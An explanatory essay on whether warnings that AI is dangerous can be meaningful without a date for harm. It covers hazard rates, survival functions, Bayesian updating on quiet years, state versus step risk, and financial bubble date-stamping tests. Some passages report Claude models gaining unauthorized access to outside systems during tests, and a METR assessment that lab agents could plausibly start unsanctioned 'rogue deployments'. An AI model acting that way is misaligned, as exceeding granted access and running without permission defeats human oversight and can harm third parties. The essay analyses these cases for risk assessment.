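# Warning that AI is dangerous without saying when harm will come

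## What it means to warn of danger without giving a date

Some people who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) predict the year disaster will strike, or give a probability that it will strike before a certain year. Others hold that the danger is real, perhaps already present, but decline to say when harm will come. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, decline to give a date in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if any developer builds an AI much smarter than humans with anything like today's methods, it will kill everyone on Earth.

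Their defence of giving no date starts from a distinction between easy and hard calls. In a passage from the book's introduction, quoted in the online review *Book Review*, they write that knowledge and effort can make some aspects of the future predictable, that others are "impossibly hard calls", and that a competent forecaster knows the difference. They count it as an easy call that people will eventually build what physics allows. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, picks out two of their illustrations. Anyone can predict that a given ticket will lose tomorrow's lottery, even though nobody knows which numbers will come up. Anyone can also predict that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, even though nobody can calculate where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later.

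Yudkowsky and Soares consider the arrival date of dangerous AI a hard call. On their book's companion website, in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they point to how badly others have predicted AI progress. Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, estimated in 2021 that the first truly general AI would arrive in 2049. A year later their estimate was 2037, and a year after that it was 2033. Superforecasters, people who consistently win forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached it in July of that year. These examples support Yudkowsky and Soares's view that dating is difficult. But the misses they list all underestimated how fast AI would progress, and a forecaster who noticed that could shorten the estimates instead of giving up on dates.

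Yudkowsky and Soares use the historical example of Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who was the first to conceive of the nuclear chain reaction, in London in 1933, and who filed a patent on it a year later, according to *How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding*. In 1939 Szilard wrote a letter warning President Roosevelt, and Time recounts that Albert Einstein signed it. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that Szilard could not have added that the first weapon would be ready for testing in six years. The United States had built one by the summer of 1945, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017).

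The letter gave Roosevelt no date for a bomb, but it did give him degrees of confidence, evidence and a course of action to consider. The Nuclear Museum's *Einstein-Szilard Letter* reproduces the text. The two physicists called it "almost certain" that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium was achievable "in the immediate future". They thought it conceivable but "much less certain" that a bomb would follow, and they suspected that it might be too heavy for an aircraft. They named the scientists whose results over the previous four months had changed the picture, and reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines. They asked for a trusted go-between, a supply of ore and money for experiments. They did not explain what would have shown Szilard to be wrong.

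One warning that came true does not show how far to trust undated warnings in general. Szilard is famous because the bomb worked, and people who warned just as earnestly about weapons that never did are mostly forgotten. A reviewer in Lawfare objects to the book on another ground, that its thesis depends on three questions Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle: how hard it is to align an AI (to give it aims that its makers would endorse), whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. If those questions are open, the outcome is not an easy call. People know that hot water melts ice because they have watched it happen many times and have a theory of heat that predicts it, but nobody has watched a species build something smarter than itself. The ice cube example does show that a person can be sure of an outcome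 without knowing the details. But the two sides disagree about whether AI resembles the ice cube, and the analogy cannot settle that.

### A bridge declared unsafe

Many warnings about AI concern how things stand now rather than where they will end up. A *state claim* is a statement that a system or field is now in a condition that makes serious harm much more likely than usual. A *timing claim* is a statement about when harm will occur, given as a date, a range or a probability by a deadline. An engineer who declares a bridge unsafe after inspecting it makes a state claim. If she adds that it will fall before next winter, she also makes a timing claim, which could be wrong even if the bridge is unsafe.

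The Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh fell on January 28, 2022, with a bus and four other vehicles on it. Inspectors had rated its superstructure "poor" since 2011. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge* (2024) that a 2014 calculation had badly overestimated what the bridge could carry. The engineers had assumed three inches of asphalt, but investigators later measured nearly double that. The engineers had also used the wrong factor for how easily the legs would buckle. Finally, they had averaged the metal lost to rust over the whole length of each leg, which hid the weakness where rust had eaten through. The city posted a weight limit of 26 tons. With all three errors corrected, the limit would have been below 3 tons, and the rules would have required the city to close the bridge.

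Suppose an engineer had correctly calculated in 2014 that the bridge was unsafe and had said so, but nobody had responded. The bridge would still have carried traffic for more than seven years. A sceptic in 2018 might have pointed to the buses crossing it and called her an alarmist. The sceptic would have been wrong, because the engineer's claim was about the strength of the steel, which anyone could have checked before the collapse by redoing the calculation.

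The inspector would have been saying that the bridge had a high *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that harm occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. Harm can still take a long time to occur when the hazard rate is high. A bridge with a 2% chance of collapsing each year is still more likely than not to be standing after thirty years. A useful warning therefore also needs a *horizon*, the period over which it is supposed to hold. For a bridge inspector, the natural horizon is the time until the next inspection.

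A *false alarm* is a declaration that a dangerous state exists when it does not, as when a city closes a bridge that could have carried its traffic. Declaring a real dangerous state is not a false alarm just because no harm has followed yet, so the sceptic of 2018 had no good argument. A *missed alarm* is a failure to declare a dangerous state that does exist. Fern Hollow was a missed alarm caused by bad *proxies*. A proxy is a measurement used to estimate, with some error, a state that nobody can see directly. Engineers cannot see a bridge's strength, so they infer it from the thickness of the asphalt, the size of the holes and a model of how the legs behave under load.

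The last term is the *base rate*, meaning how common something is in the whole population, before anyone looks at a particular case. The Congressional Research Service's *Surface Transportation Reauthorization* (2026) lists 41,685 of the 624,193 bridges on American public roads, or 6.7%, as being in poor condition in 2025. Hardly any of them will fall this year. The NTSB cautions that "poor" describes how far a bridge has deteriorated and does not imply that it is unsafe; when inspectors judge a bridge unsafe, its owner closes it. Both words describe a bridge's present state, and a speaker who has evidence only that a bridge is in poor condition can easily leave an audience believing it is unsafe.

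### What a state claim about AI can be about

Warnings about AI can shift in meaning in the same way, because people use "dangerous" to refer to three different things: what a model can do, how likely it is to cause harm given its safeguards and behaviour, and the state of the field as a whole.

Tests are the main evidence for a claim about what a model can do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets *capability thresholds* in advance, which are levels of ability at which it treats a model as dangerous in a named way. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to making known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to novel ones. The stated reason is that the model retained several weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for an earlier model, and that these limit how far it can substitute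 for scarce human experts. To dispute this judgement, a critic would have to show that the tests were too easy or too hard, or that the testers failed to draw out everything the model can do. Such test results do not show whether anyone will try to build a weapon, or whether the company's safeguards would stop them.

Claims about the likelihood of harm draw on several kinds of evidence, including how the model behaves in tests and in use, how well monitoring works, and what has already gone wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its estimate on a series of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably contain much of the harm from the misalignment the company does know about. If one of these claims is weak, the estimate can change. *Review of the "Misalignment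 in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses that part of the argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The reviewers worked only from the company's own report, so they could test its reasoning more readily than the facts behind it.

Real incidents provide evidence about this kind of claim that capability tests cannot. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low"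 to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in such tests. That change could be right even if the models had not become more dangerous, because the company had learned that it knew less than it thought. Anthropic attached no date to the new assessment, and readers have to guess what probability separates "low" from "very low".

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) makes a more specific claim about the state of risk at a given time. METR staff studied the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, 2026. They asked whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission, and sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. They concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue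 deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. This assessment covers a stated period but gives no date for any harm. METR also expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially "in the coming months", which is a loose forecast.

Four companies are only part of the field. To show that AI as a whole has entered a dangerous period, a person would need evidence about the pace of progress across all the leading developers, whether safeguards are keeping up, and whether companies and governments could stop if they had to. Officials sometimes make claims this broad about bridges. According to the NTSB, federal highway officials identified 120 bridges in Mississippi in 2017 that were in critical condition and open to traffic. Of the first six they reviewed, four had to close or needed repairs to stay open. The officials widened the review, and eventually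 the governor declared a state of emergency and 378 bridges closed. The officials could judge the bridges as a whole by inspecting each one against a common standard.

AI has no such standard for the whole field, but the OECD runs a monitor that counts incidents, in which harm has occurred, separately from hazards, in which harm is a credible prospect. The OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) includes a machine-written explanation that applies this test to an unreleased Anthropic model and describes a credible risk but no harm so far. The number of hazards would be a poor proxy for danger in the field, since it also rises when companies disclose more.

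Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned mainly with the AI field. Strictly, the thesis of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional. A reader who wants to turn it into a claim about the present has to add that developers are on course to build superintelligent AI and that nothing now in place would stop them. Both additions need their own evidence, and a person could accept the conditional while doubting either one.

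### Why compare AI with financial bubbles

There are few finished cases for testing judgements about AI, but finance has many. A bubble is a period in which an asset's price climbs far above what its expected earnings justify, largely because buyers expect to resell it for more. An economist who calls a bubble while it is under way is making a state claim, which names a regime (a lasting pattern in how the market behaves) but leaves the date of the crash open. An economist who is right about the regime can still lose money for years by betting on its end.

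Statisticians have turned this sort of judgement into a procedure. A *date-stamping test* estimates when a price series entered and left a bubble-like phase, and an analyst can run it while prices are still rising. Booms and crashes have happened many times, including in American shares in the 1920s and the late 1990s and in American housing before 2008. Researchers can therefore apply a test to old prices and see what it would have signalled at the time, including false alarms. Finance has a fuller record than any other field of people identifying a phase without saying when it will end.

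The comparison is weak in two places. First, markets produce prices every trading day in units that everyone accepts, whereas evaluators test an AI model only occasionally, must keep replacing their tests as models improve, and have no single number that combines a model's abilities, its behaviour and the strength of its safeguards. Second, and more seriously, markets have crashed often enough to give crashes a base rate, but no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Nobody can therefore count how often a supposedly dangerous state in AI led to disaster, or how long the disaster took to arrive. Investors can also improve their tests after a crash, which nobody could do after an extinction. People can still learn something from bubbles about how to make and check a claim about a regime, and about how often such claims are wrong even where data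 are abundant, but they cannot derive a hazard rate for AI from them.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades measuring the accuracy of expert predictions, described in a class that Edge (2015) published how prominent pundits appear to risk being wrong without doing so. They describe a vivid scenario but specify no conditions, time frame or likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy. A researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, looking for old long-range forecasts to grade, also found that vague wording can make a forecast impossible to judge afterwards. Someone who issues an undated warning deliberately omits the time frame. An engineer can do that and still be open to correction, because she can produce a load calculation for others to check. A person who declares only that AI is dangerous has given others nothing comparable to check. This raises the question of what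 an undated warning must contain to be more than an expression of worry.

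## How a dangerous state is linked to the time of harm

Anyone who puts a number on a present danger has also said something about how long the wait for harm is likely to be. The hazard rate connects the two. Take the hazard per year, h, add it up from the day of the warning to some later time t, allowing for any rises and falls on the way, and call the total H(t), the accumulated hazard. The chance that no harm has occurred by time t is then

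S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

Statisticians call S(t) the survival function, whether or not the event is a death. *Survival Models*, a chapter of Rodríguez's lecture notes from Princeton University, derives it with calculus, but we can also see where it comes from by dividing the wait into very short intervals. The chance of getting through one interval is one minus the hazard times the interval's length, and the chance of getting through all of them is the product of those chances. As the intervals shrink, the product approaches the exponential of minus the accumulated hazard.

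If the hazard is constant, H(t) is h times t. At 5% a year, the median wait is about 13.9 years (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.05) and the average wait is 20 years. The chance of five years without harm is exp(−0.25), or about 78%, so a correct warning of a 5% hazard would most likely be followed by five years in which nothing happened. The constant case is the easiest way to see how much can be learned from waiting. Rodríguez considers it probably too simple for real applications, and the hazard from AI is unlikely to stay the same while the technology changes.

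Harm may also never come. If H(t) grows without limit, S(t) falls to zero and harm is bound to happen eventually. If H(t) levels off at, say, 0.7, there is about an even chance that harm never happens. Rodríguez uses the example of marriage. Some people never marry, so the whole population has no average age at marriage, but it still has a marriage rate at every age. Similarly, someone who thinks that AI may or may not end in catastrophe can state a hazard for this year without having an average date of catastrophe.

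### What quiet years prove

Suppose a warner puts the hazard at 5% a year, a sceptic puts it at 1%, and an onlooker thinks each is equally likely to be right. The probability of a year without harm is 95.1% if the warner is right and 99.0% if the sceptic is. For each such year, the onlooker should therefore multiply the odds that the warner is right by the ratio of these probabilities, about 0.96. After five years without harm, the probability that the warner is right has fallen from 50% to 45%. The odds against the warner reach ten to one after about 58 such years.

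If the warner had said 20% instead, each quiet year would multiply the odds by about 0.83, and the odds would take about 12 years to fall tenfold. In general, the number of years needed for a tenfold fall is 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) divided by the gap between the two yearly hazards.

| Hazard the warner states, per year | Median wait | Chance of five quiet years | Quiet years needed to shift even odds to ten to one against, compared with 1% |
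|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34.7 years | 90% | 230 |
| 5% | 13.9 years | 78% | 58 |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 37% | 12 |
| 50% | 1.4 years | 8% | 5 |

A few years without harm can therefore discredit a confident warner but can hardly discredit one who states a low hazard, which gives people who care about their reputations a reason to keep their estimates low. A low estimate can still be worth acting on, even though waiting can hardly test it. A hazard of 2% a year adds up to a 45% chance of harm over thirty years. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) calculates what a planner acting for all of humanity should pay to avoid extinction by AI, and finds that even a small probability justifies heavy spending on safety.

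### Warnings that people repeat

People often dismiss a warning because earlier ones came to nothing. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2024) describes a patient who wants to try 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it anyway, then 250 mg, then 500 mg, each time against the doctor's advice and without harm. By now the patient thinks the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had warned that 250 mg might kill, without predicting that it would.

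Alexander works through a similar case with numbers, the fear that Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons if the United States sent Ukraine more powerful arms. Suppose that under one theory each new kind of weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear response, that under another the chance is zero, and that the two theories start out equally likely. After three new weapons and no nuclear response, the odds on the first theory are multiplied by 0.98 three times, which lowers its probability from 50% to 48.5%. Commentators who treated the three deliveries as proof that the worriers were wrong were therefore relying on very weak evidence.

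The arithmetic is right, but the 2% is Alexander's reading of what the worriers meant. If they had meant 50% for each delivery, the same three uneventful deliveries would have cut the probability of their theory to 11%. If they stated no figure at the time, nobody can tell which calculation applies, and a defender of the theory can always choose the one that lowers its probability less.

Alexander accepts that some people who give warnings discredit themselves. "Penny Panic", an invented character, says before every election that the Republicans will end democracy if they win. They win, democracy survives, and she says it again. Suppose Penny puts the chance at 90%, an onlooker thinks it is close to zero, and the onlooker starts by trusting both views equally. The onlooker's estimate is then 45%. After three Republican terms with democracy intact, it should fall to 0.09%. If Penny had said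 2%, the same three terms would barely have reduced her credibility. She loses trust because she kept giving high probabilities to things that did not happen, not because she repeated her warning.

Alexander also distinguishes Penny from the doctor by whether the risk keeps rising. Every substance is toxic at some dose, so a patient who keeps raising the dose must eventually come to harm. Nothing similar makes democracy more likely to fall with each election. In cases like the drug, Alexander wants people to start by assuming that the risk rises, and not to abandon that assumption each time a prediction fails. For example, when a pundit wrongly predicted that Fidel Castro would die within the year, the sensible response was to go back to the actuarial table, which shows the risk of death rising with age.

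### Does the danger from AI keep rising?

Alexander thinks AI is like the drug. He would be surprised if AI still could not hack important systems or help terrorists in the year 2500, so he thinks the real argument is about when it will be able to. His claim about ability has held up well, since Claude models had already gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems in the incidents that Anthropic described in 2026. But there is no actuarial table for AI, and the likelihood of harm depends on more than ability. Companies and governments can improve their safeguards between one AI model and the next, and defenders can use each generation of models to prepare for the one after it. The drug is different in this respect, because studying it does not make a patient's body more resistant between doses.

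A sceptic can find a formal version of this reply in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), whose economic model assumes that new technology directly raises the hazard of human extinction and that society can lower the hazard by giving up some consumption. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they give up more consumption for safety. If the value of extra consumption falls fast enough, the hazard rises at first and later falls, quickly enough that humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely.

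This gives the sceptic only limited support. The falling half of the curve depends on a planner who sets safety policy optimally, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that worse policy could weaken or reverse their results. They also suggest that humanity may now be on the rising half. Even if the hazard is falling, catastrophe can still be certain. In one of their illustrations, technology advances at a speed k while safety improves on a fixed schedule, and the hazard at time t is (1 + t)^(k − 2). If k is 0.5, the accumulated hazard levels off at 2, which leaves about a 14% chance of lasting survival. If k is 1.5, the hazard falls so slowly that the total grows without limit, and catastrophe is certain. A sceptic who points to better safeguards therefore has to show how fast they are improving.

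Alexander's premise is strong for what AI can do, plausible for misuse as long as safeguards lag behind, and still a hypothesis for extinction. Someone who doubts it for extinction is not making the patient's mistake.

Even if the hazard does rise, each step that passes without a catastrophe is still evidence that one is less likely to happen at all. Suppose an onlooker gives a 50% chance that AI will never cause a catastrophe, and spreads the other 50% evenly over the next ten generations of models, at 5% each. After five safe generations, the chance that a later one will cause a catastrophe has fallen from 50% to 33%, but the chance that the very next one will has risen from 5% to 6.7%. A sceptic who says the overall risk has fallen and a warner who says the next model is riskier than the first one was are therefore both right.

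### Harm that follows from an action

Alexander's Ukraine calculation counts weapons deliveries, regardless of the time between them. If the United States had sent nothing new for a decade, neither theory would have gained or lost support. Some of the danger from AI may likewise depend on particular events rather than on how much time passes.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have been the first to draw the distinction, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), according to EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*. A *state risk* comes from remaining in some condition, and it grows with the time spent there. The chance that an asteroid of a given size hits the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one hits by 2029. A *step risk* comes from moving to a new condition, and in general its size does not depend on how long the move takes. The entry names AI as perhaps the clearest example of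 a step risk. (Bostrom uses "state" more narrowly than the term "state claim" does. A state claim can be about either kind of risk, since a field may be dangerous because it is about to take a dangerous step.)

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient has a small risk of dying each day, and that risk accumulates. An operation carries a much larger risk over a few hours, and its date depends on when the surgeon is available. A step risk in AI is similar because it comes from an action that a developer decides when to take. The risk should therefore be tied to that action rather than to a calendar date.

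The risk of harm should be measured by the number of actions taken. If each action independently has a chance p of causing harm, the chance that n actions all pass safely is (1 − p)^n, however many years they take. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss a "Russian roulette" model by the economist Charles Jones that works like this. Running the same dangerous experiments sooner brings any catastrophe forward without making it more likely, though skipping some of the experiments would make it less likely.

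The quiet-years calculation also works with deployments in place of years. If the chance of harm per deployment is either 5% or 1%, and both are equally likely at first, about 56 harmless deployments make the 1% figure ten times as likely as the 5% figure. If the choice is between 20% and 1%, it takes about 11. A year without deployments adds no evidence. The calculation assumes that deployments are similar. If the danger lies in a kind of system that nobody has built yet, the harmless record of weaker systems is little evidence that it would be safe, just as surviving a 100 mg dose is little evidence that 1,000 mg is safe.

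Dates can still matter indirectly. Bostrom assumes that the risk of a launch declines as safety research advances, just as a patient may do well to wait for a better surgeon. A later launch then has a lower p, but p is still the risk of the launch. Waiting can also do harm if people are exposed to other dangers in the meantime, and how much depends on which harms are counted. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's earlier book, reports that he judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low relative to the step risk from AI. In the 2026 paper, he considers only the interests of people now alive and also counts the 170,000 who die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, which makes waiting look far more harmful.

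Many dangers from AI combine a chance of immediate harm with a continuing risk of later harm. Growiec and Prettner distinguish futures in which humanity dies out as soon as a misaligned AI takes over from futures in which it dies out later, either because chance triggers a risk that had been building in the background or because the AI learns something or gains a new ability. Less extreme cases have the same structure. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, cannot undo the release, and anyone in the world may misuse the model on any day afterwards. If the launch carries a chance p of immediate harm, followed by a constant hazard h per year, the chance of no harm t years after the launch is (1 − p) × exp(−ht). A launch that causes no immediate harm is evidence about p but provides almost no evidence about h.

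### The least a warning must contain

Suppose someone says only that AI is in a dangerous state, and ten years pass without harm. If the chance of harm was 1% a year, ten years without harm had a 90% probability, so the warner can say they had 1% in mind. After a century without harm, the warner can say 0.1%, which also makes the lack of harm 90% likely. For any period without harm, some yearly chance is low enough to make it unsurprising, so the passing of time cannot count against the claim unless the warner ruled out such low chances beforehand.

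Even a careful inspection can test a warning of danger only if the warner has named a minimum level of risk to compare the result with. Engineers could check the Fern Hollow Bridge because the rules required the city to close it if its weight limit fell below a set figure. Suppose that evaluators examined every leading AI system and somehow established that the chance of catastrophe was 0.1% a year. A warner who had never named a minimum could reply that 0.1% was the danger they meant.

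A state claim must give at least a lower bound on the chance of harm. For a state risk, the warner has to name the harm and say that its hazard is at least a certain amount per year over a stated horizon. For a step risk, the warner has to name the action and give a minimum chance that it will cause the harm. A lower bound is enough because someone can say that a hazard is at least 5% without knowing its exact value. The bound has to be clearly above the usual hazard, because otherwise the claim would be just as true of an ordinary year.

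A bound of this kind implies a minimum probability of harm by a given date. If the hazard is at least 5% a year for the next ten years, the chance of harm within those ten years is at least 39%. The second figure follows mathematically from the first, so anyone who accepts the 5% must also accept the 39%. They can still consistently refuse to name the year, because the 39% is spread over the whole decade. Forecasters can grade probabilities like these, though grading is harder when the harm has not happened yet.

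Yudkowsky and Soares partly meet the requirement. They tie harm to a specific action, building superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods, and consider harm almost certain to follow. A single such system that left people alive would badly damage their case. But their claim can be tested only after somebody has built one, and Growiec and Prettner agree with them that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try.

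The book's warning about the present state of the field is incomplete. The yearly hazard to humanity is roughly the chance that someone builds such a system in a given year, multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares put the second number near one but decline to give the first. They do say that people will eventually build what physics allows, which means the accumulated hazard grows without limit unless somebody intervenes. But that is compatible with a hazard of almost nothing for the next year, decade or century. They could complete the warning without giving a date, for example by saying that the chance of someone building such a system is at least 5% in each of the next ten years. The probability that nobody builds one in those ten years would then be at most about 60%.

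## How bubble date-stamping tests work

An economist who says a market is in a bubble can define "bubble" precisely enough for anyone with the same price data to check the claim. The best-known date-stamping tests define it by the way prices move. *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq* (Phillips, Wu and Yu, 2011) introduced a test suited to a price history with one bubble. It dated the start of the exuberance in American technology shares to mid-1995, before Alan Greenspan spoke of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996. *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1* (Phillips, Shi and Yu, working paper 2013, journal article 2015) extended the method to histories with several bubbles. Central banks around the world now use the extended test to watch markets (Chen, Chen and colleagues, *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, 2026).

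### The regression

Both tests run the same regression over and over on different stretches of the data. Caravello, Psaradakis and Sola (2023), in *Rational Bubbles*, write it in terms of price changes:

ΔY(t) = α + θ·Y(t−1) + (earlier changes) + ε(t).

Here Y(t−1) is the price level in the previous period, ΔY(t) is the change since then, α is a constant and ε(t) is random error. The earlier changes are there to absorb short-lived momentum, which might otherwise distort the estimate of θ.

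The test checks whether θ is above zero. Under the null hypothesis, θ is zero, so the price follows a random walk and its level doesn't affect the next change. If θ is above zero, a higher price leads on average to a larger rise, which leads to a still higher price. Statisticians call this *explosive behaviour*.

Suppose a share's price-to-dividend ratio goes 100, 101, 103, 104, 108, 111, 117, 125. The rises tend to get larger as the ratio climbs. Regressing the seven changes on the levels before them, leaving out the earlier changes for simplicity, gives a θ of 0.40. Dividing θ by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty, gives 5.7. If the same seven changes are shuffled so that the ratio goes 100, 104, 105, 113, 115, 118, 124, 125, it starts and finishes at the same values, but θ is −0.08 and the result of the division is −0.6. Seven changes are far too few for a real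 test, but the example shows that the result depends on the pattern of the rises and not just on how far the price has gone up.

The result also depends on which series the analyst tests. A share price that grows by a steady 1% a month rises by more dollars each month, so the raw price would look explosive. Its logarithm would not, because it rises by the same amount each month. A logarithm is explosive only if the percentage growth is speeding up. Analysts therefore usually test the logarithm of the price or, as Phillips and colleagues did for American shares, the ratio of price to dividends.

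The estimate of θ divided by its standard error is the augmented Dickey–Fuller (ADF) statistic. Economists more often use it to look for values of θ below zero, which would mean that a series tends to return to a normal level. Bubble tests look for values above zero, so they use the right tail of the statistic's distribution.

### Searching for the explosive stretch

An analyst who ran the regression once on a century of prices could easily miss a bubble, because prices that soared and then collapsed can look, over the whole period, like prices that always return to normal. Analysts therefore run the regression on many shorter windows and keep the largest result.

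Write ADF(s, e) for the statistic from a window that starts at observation s and ends at observation e. Let T be the total number of observations and m the shortest window allowed. The 2011 test fixes the start at the first observation and moves the end forward one observation at a time:

SADF = the largest ADF(1, e), for e from m to T.

The S stands for supremum, a mathematical term for the largest value. With 400 months of prices and a minimum window of 40, the analyst runs 361 regressions.

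The window's fixed start can make the test miss or misdate a second bubble, because the window then contains all of the first, including its collapse. Phillips and colleagues show that if the first bubble lasted longer than the second, the older data dominate the regression and the test generally misses the second. If the first was shorter, the test detects the second but dates its start too late, by the length of the first. For example, it would date the start of a five-year bubble three years late if a three-year bubble came before it.

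They therefore let the start vary too. For each end date e, they try every possible start and keep the largest result, which they call the backward SADF:

BSADF(e) = the largest ADF(s, e), for s from 1 to e − m + 1.

The generalized SADF is then the largest of these over all end dates:

GSADF = the largest BSADF(e), for e from m to T.

| Statistic | Windows | Question |
|---|---|---|
| SADF | Start fixed at the first observation, end varies | Did prices ever become explosive, measured from the beginning of the data? |
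| BSADF(e) | End fixed at date e, start varies | Are prices explosive at date e? |
| GSADF | Start and end both vary | Did prices become explosive anywhere in the data? |

For the same 400 months, GSADF is the largest of 65,341 results, and some of them will be high by luck. The analyst needs a *critical value*, a level that the statistic would rarely exceed if there were no bubble. To find it, Phillips and colleagues simulated 5,000 random walks of 400 observations and calculated both statistics for each. With a minimum window of 40 observations, SADF exceeded 1.50 in 5% of the walks, and GSADF exceeded 2.21 in 5%. Because GSADF searches more windows, it must reach a higher value before the analyst can declare a bubble. *Explosive Bubble Tests*, a guide to the statistics package EViews, describes a similar procedure that builds the random walks by reshuffling the random part of the actual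 price changes.

The length of the minimum window is also a trade-off. A short window can reveal a bubble soon after it begins, but a regression on few observations is unreliable and the test has to search more windows. In the simulations, cutting the minimum from 160 observations to 40 raised the 5% critical value for GSADF from 1.55 to 2.21. Caravello and colleagues give a rule of thumb from the published version of the test, setting the minimum at a fraction 0.01 + 1.8/√T of a sample of T observations, or 10% for 400 observations.

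### Turning the statistic into dates

A high GSADF shows that prices were explosive somewhere in the data, but not when. To find the dates, the analyst applies a *crossing rule* to BSADF, which has a value for every month. The bubble starts in the first month BSADF exceeds its critical value and ends in the first later month BSADF falls below it, as long as a minimum time has passed. If BSADF first crosses in March 2030 and drops back in June 2031, the analyst dates the bubble to those fifteen months.

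The minimum duration excludes brief blips. Phillips and colleagues set it at δ·log(T), where T is the number of observations and the analyst chooses δ to suit daily, monthly or yearly data. They suggest a year as one possible minimum, and accept that any such figure is arbitrary. With thirty years of monthly data and natural logarithms, a δ of about 2 gives one year.

An economic historian has the whole price series, so she can check GSADF first and look for dates only if it is high enough. A market regulator needs to know whether there is a bubble this month. GSADF does not help him much, because a bubble that burst decades ago may be why it is high. He has to recalculate BSADF each month, using only the prices available so far, and compare it with a critical value. Each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. Phillips and Shi (2018), in *Real Time Monitoring of Asset Markets*,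 published software for this monitoring, with simulated critical values that account for repeated checks.

The regulator also faces a delay that the historian doesn't, so a chart of past bubbles makes the test look quicker than it would have been in use. On the day BSADF first crosses its critical value, nobody can know whether it will stay above it long enough to count as a bubble. If the minimum is one year, the historian can date the bubble from March 2030, but the regulator could not have confirmed it until March 2031.

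### Volatility that looks like a bubble

The standard critical values come from random walks with constant *volatility* (the typical size of price changes), but real share prices go through calm and turbulent periods. Suppose a price follows a random walk with a typical monthly move of one point for eight years, then four points for a year. Upward and downward moves partly cancel out, so the typical distance travelled grows only with the square root of time. The price typically travels about 10 points over the eight calm years and about 14 points over the turbulent year. If the price rises in the turbulent year, the chart shows a long quiet stretch followed by a sudden surge, much like a bubble.

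*Testing for explosive bubbles* (2022), a review of these methods, confirms that SADF signals bubbles too often when volatility trends or shifts lastingly, although the test remains reliable when large moves cluster only temporarily. One remedy is the *wild bootstrap*, in which the analyst multiplies each actual price change by a random number that is as likely to be negative as positive. Adding up the results gives an artificial series that has no bubble but is volatile in the same months as the real one, and the analyst calculates a more accurate critical value from many such series. *Time-Transformed Test for the Explosive Bubbles under Non-stationary Volatility* (2020) describes a method that uses only the direction of each price change, not its size. Harvey, Leybourne and colleagues (2024) estimate how volatile prices were at each date, remove that volatility from the data and then run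 the flexible-start test.

In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) designed their test for shares exposed to AI, whose volatility has swung widely. They return to windows with a fixed start. Their preferred statistic is the estimate of θ multiplied by the number of observations in the window. They prove that, in large samples, changing volatility does not alter how this statistic behaves when there is no bubble. The proof assumes that average volatility settles early in the sample. It therefore covers swings around a stable average but not a lasting jump to a higher one, which the 2022 review found to be among the most troublesome cases for SADF.

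Sarkar and Wells's other main change is to give the start and end of a bubble separate thresholds. Before a bubble, prices follow a random walk, so the test for a start checks whether the statistic is too high for a random walk. Once a bubble is under way, the data already contain an explosive stretch, so the test for an end checks whether the statistic is too low for a bubble. They simulated both cases. They set the entry threshold at a level that the statistic exceeds in about 10% of random walks, and the exit threshold at a level that it falls below in about 10% of series with bubbles. For n observations, they approximate the entry threshold as log(n)/10 and the exit threshold as log(n)/2.

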